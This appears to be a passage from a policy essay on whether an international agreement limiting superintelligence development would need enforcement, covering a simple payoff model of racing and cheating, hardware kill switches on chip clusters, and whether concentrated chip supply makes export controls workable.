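*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an agreement on superintelligence would probably need little enforcement. It describes the race to build it as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to keep to a limit if the other does too. If leaders understood how dangerous the race was, the prospect of conflict might be enough to restrain them.

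The simplified version of Drezner's model can show when this works. Suppose an advanced AI project is worth 60 to each of two governments, but any such project, whoever runs it, exposes both to a danger equivalent to a loss of 100 each. As before, *w* is the weight each government puts on the other's gains and losses.

| Value to a government, compared with both keeping the limit | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.8 |
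|---|---|---|
| Both governments race | −32 | −8 |
| It cheats while the other keeps the limit | −20 | 40 |

Both friendly and hostile governments prefer the limit to a race. A friendly government would not cheat even if nobody could catch it, but a hostile one would, because it counts 80 of its rival's loss as its own gain. If the rival noticed at once and restarted its own project, however, the hostile government would end up in a race and lose 8. The argument therefore depends on quick detection between rivals, and sanctions would add only a further penalty.

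The example treats the danger as an ordinary loss. If both governments believed the danger was human extinction, neither would take comfort from the other's destruction, and *The Manhattan Trap* would be right that a limit would hardly need enforcement. A government that thinks the danger is small is a harder case, because it would see the limit as a way to hold it back. Sanctions might then be needed in the situation where, judging by the record, they work least well.

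Some proposals would build enforcement into the hardware. Finke describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding the keys. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. With a working switch, enforcement would not depend on a coalition's willingness to bear costs for years. But a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

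### Does a small group of suppliers make AI easier to restrict?

The best reason to expect an AI limit to do better than the grain embargo is that few firms can make the restricted goods. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration currently allows tracking and export controls to keep new chips under supervision. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar idea, the researcher Haydn Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

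Theories of sanctions support part of this argument, because small coalitions are easier to monitor and chips have fewer outside suppliers who could defeat a ban than grain or oil do.

But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which have caused most of the trouble in the chip coalition. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising joint action against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign. China said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

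The small number of suppliers would help most against countries that have few chips and can't make their own. It would help less against China, which makes AI chips with older machines and already has many foreign chips. Foreign suppliers could stop new deliveries to the United States, but American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and already own a very large stock. Allies that depend on the United States for their security would also have to be willing to cut it off.
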